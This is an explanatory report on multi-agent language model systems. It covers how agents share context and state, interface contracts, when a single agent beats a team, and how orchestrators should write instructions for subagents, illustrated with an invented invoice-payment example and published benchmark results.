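# Shared context and interface contracts in multi-agent language model systems

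## Agents as components, and what they share

In a multi-agent language model system, several agents work on one task and pass instructions, facts and results to one another. Engineers use such systems to write software, automate research and handle office work. Each agent is a large language model that runs in a loop with instructions, tools and its own context window. On each pass through the loop, the model produces text, ordinary code carries out any action specified in the text (such as a search, a calculation or a bank transfer), and the result goes back to the model as text. *Loosely-Structured Software* (2026) describes the loop's usual four modules: memory, planning, action, and a profile that sets the agent's role.

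The context is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output, and the context window is the maximum length of that text. Anthropic's *Context windows*, in its Claude documentation, compares the window to a working memory and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text used in training. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists a window of 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for models such as Claude Opus 5.5. It equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so 1 million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages.

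A model can draw only on its training and the text in its context. Anthropic's tutorial *Parametric memory and context* lists three sources for an answer: training, what the user puts into the conversation, and what the model looks up. The last two both reach the model as text in its context. Training can supply the knowledge of what an invoice is, but not the amount on one that arrived this morning. If one agent has read that amount, a second agent has no access to it until a message or file brings it into the second agent's context.

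This report uses one invented example from here on, in which a firm asks its agents to pay an invoice for 12,400 euros. Payments above 10,000 euros need a manager's approval. Only the payment agent may see the bank details, which are in the firm's own records and not on the invoice. Three agents do the work. The orchestrator divides the task, instructs the other agents and combines their results. The invoice reader and the payment agent are subagents, which carry out the parts of the task that the orchestrator assigns them. The invoice reader extracts the supplier, the amount and the due date. The orchestrator then obtains the approval, and the payment agent looks up the account and makes the transfer.

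In this report, "handoff" means both the passing of work from one agent to another and the message that carries it. How much a handoff carries depends heavily on the software. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a subagent has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions, and it returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, the receiving agent gets the entire conversation history unless the developer adds a filter. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" only when a specialist takes over the next response. It describes a separate pattern in which a manager agent calls specialists as tools. The invoice system follows the manager pattern, but its messages are handoffs in the wider sense used here.

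### Four things agents can have in common

People who argue about whether agents should "share" often mean different things by the word. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) offers a way to distinguish these meanings. It describes an agent by its underlying model, private memory and role prompt. Everything outside any one agent's private memory is shared state, which Akhbari divides by lifetime and place: a message log or workspace that lasts for a single run, the outside world the agents act on (such as a database or code repository), and a store that persists between runs. For passing work between agents, this gives four things that two agents might have in common.

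Agents may have the same instructions. If the prompts of both the orchestrator and the payment agent contain an approval rule, that rule is shared context, meaning text that more than one agent reads. It is shared state only if at least one of those agents can change it.

Agents may share a message history as either context or state. If a handoff includes a copy of the conversation, that copy is shared context, because later changes to the original don't affect it. A live log that every agent appends to is shared state, because each new entry changes what the next agent reads.

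Agents most obviously share stored records, such as files, databases, and memory that persists after a run ends. A wrong entry made on Monday can reach an agent that starts on Friday with an otherwise empty context.

Finally, two agents may run on the same underlying model without communicating. Akhbari still counts them as two, because an agent in this vocabulary has private memory that persists across its turns. A critic counts as an agent if it keeps a running scratchpad, but only as a module if it is called afresh each time. Yet two agents on the same model may well fail in the same way. If the invoice gives the sum in continental notation as "12.400" and the reader takes it for twelve euros and forty cents, a second copy of the same model, asked to check the figure, could easily make the same mistake.

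### Three principles

One school of design treats agents the way engineers treat parts of a machine. It rests on three principles.

1. Fixed interface: each agent deals with the rest of the system only through declared inputs, outputs and permitted actions, and the declaration stays the same when someone changes what is inside the agent.
2. No shared state: there is no memory, file or other record that more than one agent can read and at least one can change.
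3. No hidden channels: no agent influences another by a route that the declared interfaces do not list.

The three principles overlap but are not the same. For example, a ledger that two agents openly write to is shared state, even though nothing about it is hidden. Agents can have the same instructions and use the same model without violating any of the three principles.

A fixed interface is meant to make components replaceable. The firm should be able to swap in an invoice reader that uses a newer model, provided it takes the same input and returns the same fields. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) defines an agent as a function α(σ, ω), where σ is the part of the system's state that the agent's role may read and ω supplies every response from outside, including the language model's. Under this definition, a conventional program, a language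 model or a person typing at a terminal can all fill the same role. The interface covers permitted actions as well as messages, and there can be very few of them. Akhbari cites Glia, a system for designing inference software, in which the supervisor agent is not allowed to invoke any operations.

Agents that share no state can be tested separately. If the reader's output depends only on the document it is given, a tester can evaluate it by feeding it a few hundred invoices. If it also depends on a shared notes file, the tester has to reproduce every condition in which the other agents might have left that file. The gain is smaller than in ordinary software because agents are partly random. As Akhbari notes, repeated runs on one task produce a spread of behaviours, so a test gives a success rate rather than a pass or fail. The function α(σ, ω) is deterministic only because its definition counts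 the model's answer as an input. An auditor can therefore replay a past run exactly, but the replay doesn't guarantee how the model will answer in future runs.

The ban on hidden channels is meant to contain errors. When the interfaces list every route between agents, they also list every route an error can take, so a check on the amount field will receive every wrong amount that leaves the reader, though it may not recognise the amount as wrong. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* is stricter than the principle requires, because its agents cannot send each other messages at all. It also treats a tool that reads a field outside the agent's slice as a violation, since the tool's answer brings that field into the agent's output. This leak is easy to overlook, and restricting an agent achieves little if its tools are left unrestricted.

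All three principles are easy to break in the invoice system. The interface is not fixed if a developer can update the reader so that it returns the amount before tax, still as a number and under the same field name. If the 12,400 euros include 24 percent tax, the field now holds exactly 10,000, which is not above the limit, and the payment goes out without approval. Shared state can cause an error if the reader and the payment agent both use a file of notes on suppliers. The reader writes "approved" beside a supplier whose registration is in order, and the payment agent takes this to mean that the manager has approved this payment. There is a hidden channel if the payment agent's declared output is "paid" or "not paid", but the software attaches the full transcript of its tool calls to every result. The transcript contains the account number, so the number enters the orchestrator's context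 even though the orchestrator was never supposed to see it.

Designers say they want this kind of separation. *Design principles*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends single-purpose agents with declared scope and explicit limits on the grounds that they are easier to evaluate, secure and replace. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a review, found that 53 studies, half of the total, had modularity as a design goal, meaning the ability to confine a change to one component. Only five aimed for analysability, which includes being able to diagnose the cause of a failure, and two aimed to make agents reusable in other systems. These counts cover only design goals, so they don't measure how often modular designs achieved them. The gap is still striking, since much of the reason for using modules is to make faults easier to find and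 parts easier to reuse.

### Where the principles come from

The component school took its ideas from software engineering, where they are half a century old. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, compared two designs for a small program that takes lines of text, rotates each line through all its word orders and prints the results alphabetically. The conventional design made each processing step a module, and every module relied on knowing how the lines were stored in memory. In the alternative, each module hid one design decision from all the others. Both designs work, but storing the lines differently means changing every module in the conventional design and only one in the alternative. Parnas's contribution was this criterion for dividing a program into modules, which he called information hiding. The expected benefits of modules were already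 familiar, and Parnas quotes a 1970 textbook by Gouthier and Pont on two of them, independent testing of each module and errors traceable to specific modules.

Parnas acknowledged two problems that also apply to agents. The alternative design could run much slower, because control passes between modules far more often. An interface can also guarantee too much, not just too little. One of Parnas's own modules guaranteed an ordering that its users didn't need, which ruled out some good ways of building it, and Parnas classed this as a design error.

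The idea of components that interact only by passing messages comes from artificial intelligence research. *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence* (Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger, 1973) proposed building everything, from data structures to whole processes, out of "actors" whose only behaviour is to send messages to other actors. Each actor has an "intention" that checks whether the prerequisites for an incoming message hold. Hewitt and colleagues call this the actor's contract with the outside world, and how the actor fulfils it "is its own business". One component can replace another if it satisfies the same interfaces. Hewitt and colleagues also use the slogan "Global state considered harmful", but to criticise a way of defining programming languages, not shared files.

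*Applying “Design by Contract”* (Meyer, 1992) develops the idea of a contract from the example of a courier in Paris. The client must bring a package of no more than 5 kilograms and pay 100 francs, and the courier must deliver it within four hours. Each side's obligation is the other's benefit, and the No Hidden Clauses rule prevents the courier from adding conditions later. In software, the caller must meet a precondition and the routine must then deliver a postcondition, which determines who is at fault when something goes wrong. The orchestrator is at fault if it sends the payment agent a request for 12,400 euros with no approval attached, but the payment agent is at fault if the request is in order and it pays the wrong sum. An interface contract for agents likewise states, in checkable form, what an agent may assume about its input and must guarantee about its output and conduct.

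Eric Drexler has argued for bounded components on grounds of safety. Making a model behave acceptably in one role, on short tasks with designated inputs and a limited set of actions, is much easier than making a general-purpose chatbot behave well under anything the public might type. Drexler's "role architectures" therefore split ambitious work among systems that propose plans, evaluate them, carry them out step by step and revise them, while people make the choices and no single output carries high stakes. One model can fill all the roles under different prompts, which keeps the cost down, but the proposer and the evaluator may then have the same blind spots. Drexler accepts lasting memory for tasks that need it and proposes keeping it in a form that people can audit, which Drexler concedes may be difficult.

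The opposite tradition also produced a working system, Hearsay-II, a 1970s speech recognition program that understood connected speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words and interpreted 90 percent of test sentences correctly. In *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*, Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues describe a set of independent programs, called knowledge sources, that communicate through one global database, the blackboard. One program turns sound segments into guesses at syllables, another turns syllables into guesses at words, and others assemble phrases. Any of them can post a hypothesis on the blackboard or modify one already there. Changes to the blackboard trigger the programs, which do not call each other. For example, a new syllable starts the word program.

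This design violates the ban on shared state about as thoroughly as possible, with good reason, since its programs need one another's partial guesses. The sound alone may not settle whether a speaker said "till Bob rings" or "tell Bob brings". Grammar may favour one reading and the neighbouring words another, and the system reaches an answer only by letting guesses at every level support or undercut each other. Erman and colleagues could not have fixed in advance which program would need which guess. Much the same worry about what each component will need drives the present dispute over how much context agents should share. *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (2025), from the AI agent company Cognition, calls the common pattern of splitting a task among subagents and combining their results "very fragile".

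## Deciding how to divide the work and what each agent sees

A designer who splits a task among agents must decide how many of them may change the work and what text each one starts with. An agent can start with the full history of the task, a summary of that history, or a clean context that holds only its own instructions and inputs. Cognition and Anthropic published advice on these choices one day apart in June 2025. Their advice seemed to conflict, and researchers have since tested much of it.

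### The argument for sharing everything

Cognition builds its case on one example, in which an orchestrator has to produce a clone of Flappy Bird, a phone game where the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. The orchestrator assigns the moving background and pipes to one subagent and the bird to another. The first subagent misreads its task and makes scenery in the style of Super Mario Bros. The second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A final agent then has to combine the two parts, even though both subagents misunderstood their tasks.

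Cognition's post recommends sharing full traces, meaning the whole record of messages, tool calls and results. Copying the original request to both subagents would help, but Cognition doesn't think it is enough. In a real product, the request usually takes shape over several turns of conversation, and the orchestrator may have made tool calls before dividing the task. Any of those details can change what a subtask means.

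Even that leaves a problem. Two subagents with the same complete history can still deliver a bird and a background in clashing visual styles, because they work at the same time and neither sees what the other is doing. The argument has three premises, of which Cognition states the first and third outright and leaves the second to the example:

1. Every action carries decisions that nobody wrote down. Drawing a bird means choosing a size, an outline and a palette.
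2. Agents that cannot see each other's actions will make some of these decisions differently.
3. Conflicting decisions spoil the combined result, even if each part is sound by itself.

Cognition concludes that designers should by default rule out any system in which an agent acts without seeing the decisions relevant to its action. The simplest remaining design is a single agent that works through the task in sequence. For tasks too long for one context window, Cognition adds a second model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition warns that this compression is hard to get right.

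One objection to the second premise is that the agents could talk to each other. Cognition's answer in 2025 was that agents were not yet good enough at that kind of discussion. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026) split an eight-step calculation among agents, one step each, and every run failed on a rounding convention that two of them needed to agree on. The agents discussed the convention every time but never settled it. Seeing each other's views was not enough, because neither agent had the job of deciding. A single agent has the advantage of making all the decisions as well as seeing them, which the slogan "share context" leaves out.

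The third premise holds only where the parts have to fit together, as a bird and its background do. Lists of different companies' directors don't have to match.

### What several agents can add

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes the second kind of task. A lead agent plans the research, starts three to five subagents that search in parallel, and combines what they return. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outscored a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent on Anthropic's internal research test. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the search, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

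Anthropic's agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. The 90.2 percent gain therefore probably reflects both the division of labour and the extra tokens. Anthropic mainly credits the extra tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80 percent of the variance in performance.

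Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic warned that multi-agent systems are poorly suited to tasks where all agents need the same context or where there are many dependencies between agents, and it put most coding in that group. Cognition accepted subagents that only answer questions, as Claude Code's mostly did at the time. Search subagents read and report, and one agent then decides what the findings mean, so few of the subagents' implicit decisions can conflict.

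### One agent against several on the same budget

To separate the effect of dividing the work from the effect of using more computation, an experimenter has to give the single agent as much computation as the team. Tran and Kiela (2026) made this comparison in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, using questions that require chaining several facts. They capped the thinking tokens, which a model uses for intermediate reasoning. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, a single agent averaged 41.8 percent correct across four models and two datasets, compared with 37.9 percent for a sequence of agents passing messages forward and 38.8 percent for a debate between agents. At 10,000 tokens, the debate averaged 42.0 percent and the single agent 42.6 percent. Teams were clearly ahead only at 100 tokens, which was too few for either design to reason usefully.

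Tran and Kiela also offer a proof of why a single agent should do at least as well. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple: whoever holds C could write the messages M and then decide exactly as the team would. The best achievable error rate from C is therefore never higher than the best from M.

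The proof makes two assumptions that can fail. The first is that the model makes full use of C. The sequential team overtook the single agent when Tran and Kiela replaced 70 percent of the tokens in the context with random ones, but not when they added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic. The second is that the messages contain nothing from outside C. In Anthropic's research system, the messages include information from pages that the subagents fetch and the lead agent has never read.

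*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) turns this second point into a condition: messages between agents can add information about the answer only if the agents receive different evidence. Extra agents may still help by doing more computation, but one agent can do that too, for instance by answering a question several times and taking the majority answer. The paper audits nine earlier studies, in which a team beat a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of those, the advantage disappeared once the single model could take several samples. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than baselines with repeated samples or a matched budget.

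Agents can gain information by working together only if they have different evidence, but that doesn't guarantee a gain. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own test with split evidence, debating agents collectively had the facts but failed to combine them, and they scored lower than random guessing among four choices would.

Some results favor teams. On MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) measured 70.0 percent for debate and 71.4 percent for a layered mixture of models, against 68.7 percent for majority voting, all within about 20 times the compute of one ordinary answer. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found debate 1.5 points below voting on the same benchmark. When all agents read the same question, using a team changes the score by a few points in either direction, which is a weak reason to build one.

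### Which tasks divide well

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison. It covers 260 configurations of nine models on six benchmarks, with the same prompts and tools and a matched budget. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents never communicate, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directs and checks the other agents. In decentralised teams, agents discuss the task with one another. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct discussion between agents.

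| Benchmark | Single agent's score | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks (WorkBench) | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software fixes (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
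| Planning in Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change over all teams was −0.3 percent, but this average hides differences between tasks. A financial question can be split into regulatory news, company filings and effects on operations, which three agents can study in parallel. Crafting an item in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing materials and taking a final action. In the team version, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the only necessary step. The two software benchmarks used only 20 tasks per configuration, so any one of their small differences means little.

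Kim and colleagues also propose that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent solves more than about 45 percent of tasks. This threshold comes from a regression in which the effect of team size is proportional to 0.040 − 0.236P, where P is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The effect reaches zero at P = 0.17, or roughly 45 percent in ordinary units. However, the first coefficient is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the second is only suggestive after correction for multiple comparisons. WorkBench is also an exception, since the best team there improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9 percent. The threshold is therefore only a rule of thumb, but a reasonable one, since it was right for 94 percent of 16 pairings of model and benchmark on the two software sets.

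The same paper reports "error amplification" of 17.2 times for independent agents and 4.4 times for centralised ones. These ratios estimate, from the tokens in execution traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, so the first doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. The ratio of failed tasks is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Independent teams succeeded 37.0 percent of the time and single agents 46.6 percent, so their failure rates were 63.0 and 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. Centralised teams succeeded 46.3 percent of the time, almost the same as single agents. In the regression, the amplification factor had no significant effect of its own. The results still fit the view that someone should compare the agents' outputs, since the independent design omitted this comparison.

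Kim and colleagues tested models from 2025. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) provides newer evidence on coding, from agents that built whole programs scored on hidden tests. On randomly drawn tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 Sol, allowing an agent to use subagents raised the score by 1 to 5 percentage points and multiplied the cost by 2.6 to 3.8. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points. At equal cost, a single agent matched or beat an agent with subagents.

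Teams did better on hard tasks, but often largely because a lone GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its own checks passed. On sixteen hard tasks, subagents added 8.8 points on average and nearly quadrupled the cost. Telling a single agent, in one extra sentence, to probe a working copy of the target program first added 6.7 points and raised the cost by half. The median gains were lower, at 4.9 points for subagents and 1.3 for the extra sentence, so a few tasks account for much of the benefit, especially for the sentence. With GPT-6.1 Sol, which works longer before it stops, the gain from subagents fell to 2.8 points.

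Lyu and colleagues found a more durable advantage for teams in some very long runs. On one program, a single agent put all 7,728 lines of code in one file, while the team wrote 22 files and finished clearly ahead even at equal cost. In another case, though, the main agent wrote the core of a Lua interpreter and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed, 69 depended on access to the interpreter's call stack. No agent on the team had provided that access and, as with the rounding convention, none was responsible for it.

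*Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, recommends using one agent until a specific phase of broad exploration would clearly go better with parallel, isolated contexts than with sequential search. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* recommends dividing work by the context it needs rather than by type of activity. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for the code's design. When Anthropic tried separate agents for planning, implementing, testing and reviewing, the agents spent more tokens on coordination than on the work.

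### What a long history costs

Giving every agent all the information can make it perform worse, because models use long contexts imperfectly, a decline that researchers call "context rot". *CORVUS* (2026) reviews evidence that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt, and that longer inputs can lower performance even when the relevant facts are retrieved perfectly. Long histories are also normal in agent work. According to *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026), one coding model averaged 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem on a set of software tasks. Many agents therefore compact their history, replacing old material with a shorter version, usually when the context window is almost full or after a fixed interval, regardless of what they are doing at the time.

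Compressing an agent's history can make its success rate fall faster as tasks get longer. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared agents with an unmodified history, a compressed one and one padded with irrelevant text, on tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Each doubling of the number of steps multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the unmodified history, 0.67 with the padded one and 0.50 with the compressed one. At these rates, an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time would succeed about 72 percent of the time on a task twice as long with an unmodified history, and about 67 percent with a compressed one. Padding lowered success overall, but the decline on longer tasks came mainly from having more dependent steps.

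A larger context window can also help directly. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 5.8 points higher with a window of 1 million tokens than with one of 200,000 after two hours, and 4.4 points higher after twelve, even though both versions could keep notes in files.

These results fit together if the value of a history depends on how much of it the next step needs. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, put this into a formula. Let M be the first agent's full context, m the message it passes on, X the second agent's own instructions and Y what the second agent must produce. The gain from sending m instead of M is

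G = H(M | m) − β [ I(M; Y | X) − I(m; Y | X) ].

The first term is the amount of information the message leaves out. The bracketed term is the useful information lost, and β sets how heavily that loss counts. Sending the full history makes both terms zero. A clean start sends nothing, so the gain becomes H(M) − β I(M; Y | X), which is large when a long history contains little that the second agent needs. A good summary cuts most of the history but keeps the relevant facts.

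In this account, β grows with model ability, because a stronger model handles clutter better and makes more use of detail. Yu and colleagues ran 18 comparisons across five benchmarks and three models. Short messages helped consistently when they preserved nearly everything relevant, especially with weaker models. When the messages dropped needed facts, the gain shrank or became a loss, especially with stronger models. Since β stands in for model ability and has no independently known value, the formula is better for explaining this pattern than for predicting the gain in a new system. It does imply that when designers move to a stronger model, they should revisit earlier decisions to trim context.

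A conversation history can also mislead an agent about what to do next. Lyu and colleagues took programs that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours and compared resuming the same conversation with starting a series of new ones on the same code. The new conversations were ahead over the first hour in all six comparisons, although only one ended clearly higher. In that comparison, the resumed agent spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh agents read the notes and the manual, tested a wider range of features and gained 10 to 20 tests within half an hour.

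### One writer, several advisers

Ten months after writing Cognition's 2025 post, Walden Yan revised its advice in *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026). Yan still sees little practical use for groups of agents that write in parallel. A narrower arrangement does work in Cognition's products, with one agent making all the changes and the others advising it. This single-writer rule avoids the harm described in the original argument's second premise, because advisers can disagree without leaving conflicting code behind.

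One agent can advise another by reviewing its work. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, submits its work as pull requests, or proposed changes to a program. A separate agent reviews them and finds an average of 2 bugs in each, about 58 percent of them severe, such as logic errors and security holes. Cognition found that this worked best when the two agents shared no context beforehand. The reviewer then has to work out what the code does from the code alone, and it can question things that the coding agent accepted, such as a user's instruction to build something insecurely. It also starts without the hours of history that the coding agent has accumulated.

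The other adviser is a stronger model that a cheaper one consults when it gets stuck. Here, in contrast to the first adviser, Cognition found that sharing a copy of the full context worked better, because a cheaper model that sent only part of it might leave out something the stronger one needed. Broad questions such as "what should I do?" also worked better than narrow ones. The arrangement still worked poorly when the main model was too weak to recognise when it needed help, but it worked well between leading models from different companies.

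The two findings are compatible because the advisers have different jobs. The reviewer judges finished code, and most of what it needs is in that code or the surrounding code, which it can read for itself. The history of how the code was written makes the input longer and may include the assumption that caused the bug. The consultant has to recommend a next step, which depends on what the user wants, what the agent has already tried and what failed. All of that is in the history, and a weaker model would struggle to pick out the important parts. In Yu and colleagues' terms, leaving out the history loses little for the reviewer but a great deal for the consultant.

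In both cases the writer keeps the full context and uses it to filter the advice. A reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions will sometimes object to things the user asked for, and without this filtering the two agents can loop or drift outside the task.

These are a company's figures for its own product. Yan doesn't say how many pull requests they cover or how many of the reported bugs were false alarms, and gives no numbers for a reviewer that did share context. Anthropic reports similar experience with agents that only verify, and likewise attributes their success to how little context they need, though it warns that they tend to declare success after running one or two tests. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) found in a controlled comparison that single agents wrote review comments and revised code about as well as teams of agents specialised in different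 aspects of quality, and sometimes better. That is a reason to be sceptical of adding more reviewers, but it isn't evidence about whether the reviewer should see the author's history.

A clean context also can't remove errors that come from training, so a second copy of the model can misread the invoice's "12.400" just as the first did. Yan argues that two copies of a model in different contexts differ more in their biases than one person would across both jobs. That may be true of biases picked up during the task.

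Cognition now also offers a manager agent that splits large projects among child agents. This is hard to reconcile with the single-writer rule because the children write code too. Yan reports that making it feel coherent took more work than expected, partly because agents act as if they share state with their children when they don't.

### Matching the design to the task

In the table below, a writer is an agent that is allowed to change the final product. The rows on review and advice are based mainly on companies' experience, and the others mostly on controlled comparisons. Security may be a reason to share less than the table suggests, as with the bank details in the invoice system.

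| Kind of task | Writers | What to share | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short chains of dependent steps, such as planning | One | One continuous history | Every team in the planning tests of Kim and colleagues did worse than a single agent |
| Broad search over independent questions | One, with several readers | A separate question and a clean start for each reader; only findings come back | Findings rarely conflict, and Anthropic measured a large gain, at nearly four times the tokens |
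| Lookup in bulky records, such as reading an invoice | One, with one reader | The question, and in return the few fields the writer needs | Anthropic recommends this where most of the retrieved text is irrelevant to the main task |
| A program of ordinary difficulty | One | Full history, with an instruction to check the result thoroughly | At equal cost, a single agent matched or beat teams in the tests of Lyu and colleagues |
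| A large program with separable modules | Several, each with its own files, and a named owner for every interface | The specification and all decisions that cross modules | Teams wrote more modular code, but lost tests at interfaces that no agent owned |
| A long run that has stopped improving | One at a time | The code and notes, with an empty conversation | Fresh sessions made faster early progress in all six comparisons by Lyu and colleagues |
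| Review of finished work | One, the original author | The work and the criteria, without the history | A clean context worked best for Yan, and the author can filter the objections |
| Advice on a difficult step | One, the agent that asks | A copy of the full history | The right next step depends on what the agent has already tried |

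## Writing instructions for another agent

When a subagent starts with a clean context, the orchestrator's instruction has to supply everything about the task that the subagent can't look up. The orchestrator writes that instruction after reading the user's request, several tool results and its own plan. "Pay the approved invoice" is complete to a reader with that context, because only one invoice is under discussion and the approval is a few messages back. The payment agent has none of those messages, so it doesn't know which invoice the instruction refers to, which defaults apply to details the instruction omits (such as whether the amount is before or after tax), or which aim takes priority if two conflict.

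*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and the available context together don't determine one intended sequence of actions. An instruction that is clear in the orchestrator's context can therefore become ambiguous when it is passed to a subagent with a different context. The orchestrator has trouble noticing this because it still has the missing facts in its own context when it rereads the instruction. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out that the interface between an orchestrator and a subagent is basically a prompt, so a correct specification depends on how well the orchestrator writes.

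### Four kinds of ambiguity

A reference is unclear when the writer has one thing in mind but the reader could take it to mean several. If a firm has two open invoices from the same supplier, "the invoice" could mean either. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AgentAsk*, use the term "referential drift" for the failure that results when one agent passes on a pronoun, a variable name or a record key without saying what it stands for, and later agents take it to refer to different things.

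Without a stated boundary, two subagents can't tell where one's work ends and the other's begins. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent explored the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. A subagent can't detect this fault because its own instruction looks complete and only the orchestrator can compare it with the others.

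If instructions don't say what counts as finished, the agent decides for itself when to stop. Anthropic contrasts "make sure it works" with "Run the full test suite and report all failures". An agent can satisfy the first by running one test. In the invoice system, the payment agent might report success once the bank has received the order, even though the bank could still reject it.

Two instructions can also conflict even if each is clear by itself. Suppose the orchestrator tells the payment agent to pay by Friday, but the agent's standing prompt forbids payments above 10,000 euros without a manager's approval, and the manager is away until Monday. The writer can resolve such conflicts by stating which instruction takes priority. For example, in a prompt from *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of delegation, a section that assigns work to particular subagents "strictly overrides" the orchestrator's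 default judgment about delegating.

### What builders found

To reduce duplicated and misdirected research, Anthropic taught the lead agent to include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries in every delegation. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple queries, so Anthropic added guidelines on effort to the lead agent's prompt. The guidelines are one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for finding a simple fact, two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each for a direct comparison, and more than ten subagents for complex research.

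Anthropic doesn't report how much these changes improved results by themselves, but it does report the effect of improving a tool description, a related kind of instruction. One agent tested a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Later agents that used the new description completed their tasks in 40 percent less time.

*SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen et al., 2026) found that research subagents given only a task tended to search aimlessly or investigate facts that the main agent had already confirmed. It therefore requires the main agent to write as if to a new collaborator, explaining why the subtask matters, what it has established, what remains uncertain and which directions it has ruled out. A model trained on runs that followed these and other delegation rules scored 68.1 on BrowseComp, a web search test, up from 43.4 for the model it started from. Training, delegation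 and better instructions all changed together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the fuller instructions.

Writers of instructions can easily forget to list what has already been ruled out, because they no longer think about ideas they have abandoned. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system that turns mathematics from physics into computer-checked proofs. Its orchestrator can give a subagent a file of statements known to be false, with counterexamples. Without the file, a new subagent could spend hours trying to prove one of them.

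Cognition's manager agents were too prescriptive, which Yan attributes to training on small, narrow delegations, and this backfired when the manager didn't know the code well. They also wrongly assumed that they shared state with their child agents. A manager can make both mistakes in one message by dictating a method when the child could have chosen a better one after reading the code, and by leaving out facts from its own conversation that the child can't recover. By default, the child agents also didn't report discoveries that other agents needed.

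More detailed instructions don't always change the result. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) compared plain prompts with explicit statements of the task, the agent's authority and the conditions for acceptance. All 64 runs passed hidden checks and none exceeded its authority, so the tasks were too easy to reveal any difference in correctness. *MECoBench* (2026), which studies agents working together in simulated physical environments, found the largest gains when one agent asked another to do something concrete, such as grab, check or place an object. Broad assignments of rooms or subtasks helped only slightly when agents worked in parallel, and hurt when the steps had to follow in sequence. The study identified these messages by keywords in the agents' transcripts, so some of the pattern may come from stronger teams making more concrete requests.

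### How often the reader asks

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to unclear instructions into three groups: asking for clarification, stating an assumption and proceeding, and proceeding without any sign of having noticed the ambiguity. The third is the most dangerous because the orchestrator can't tell from the result that there was an assumption to check.

The largest experiment concerns instructions from a user to an agent. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and made the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. They ran each version on five models in four harnesses (the software that manages a model's context and tools), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded if the agent finished the intended task and obeyed all its constraints, including any the instruction had omitted. No one answered the agents'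 questions. To estimate the effect of answers, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result on the full instruction.

| Instruction | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Success | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
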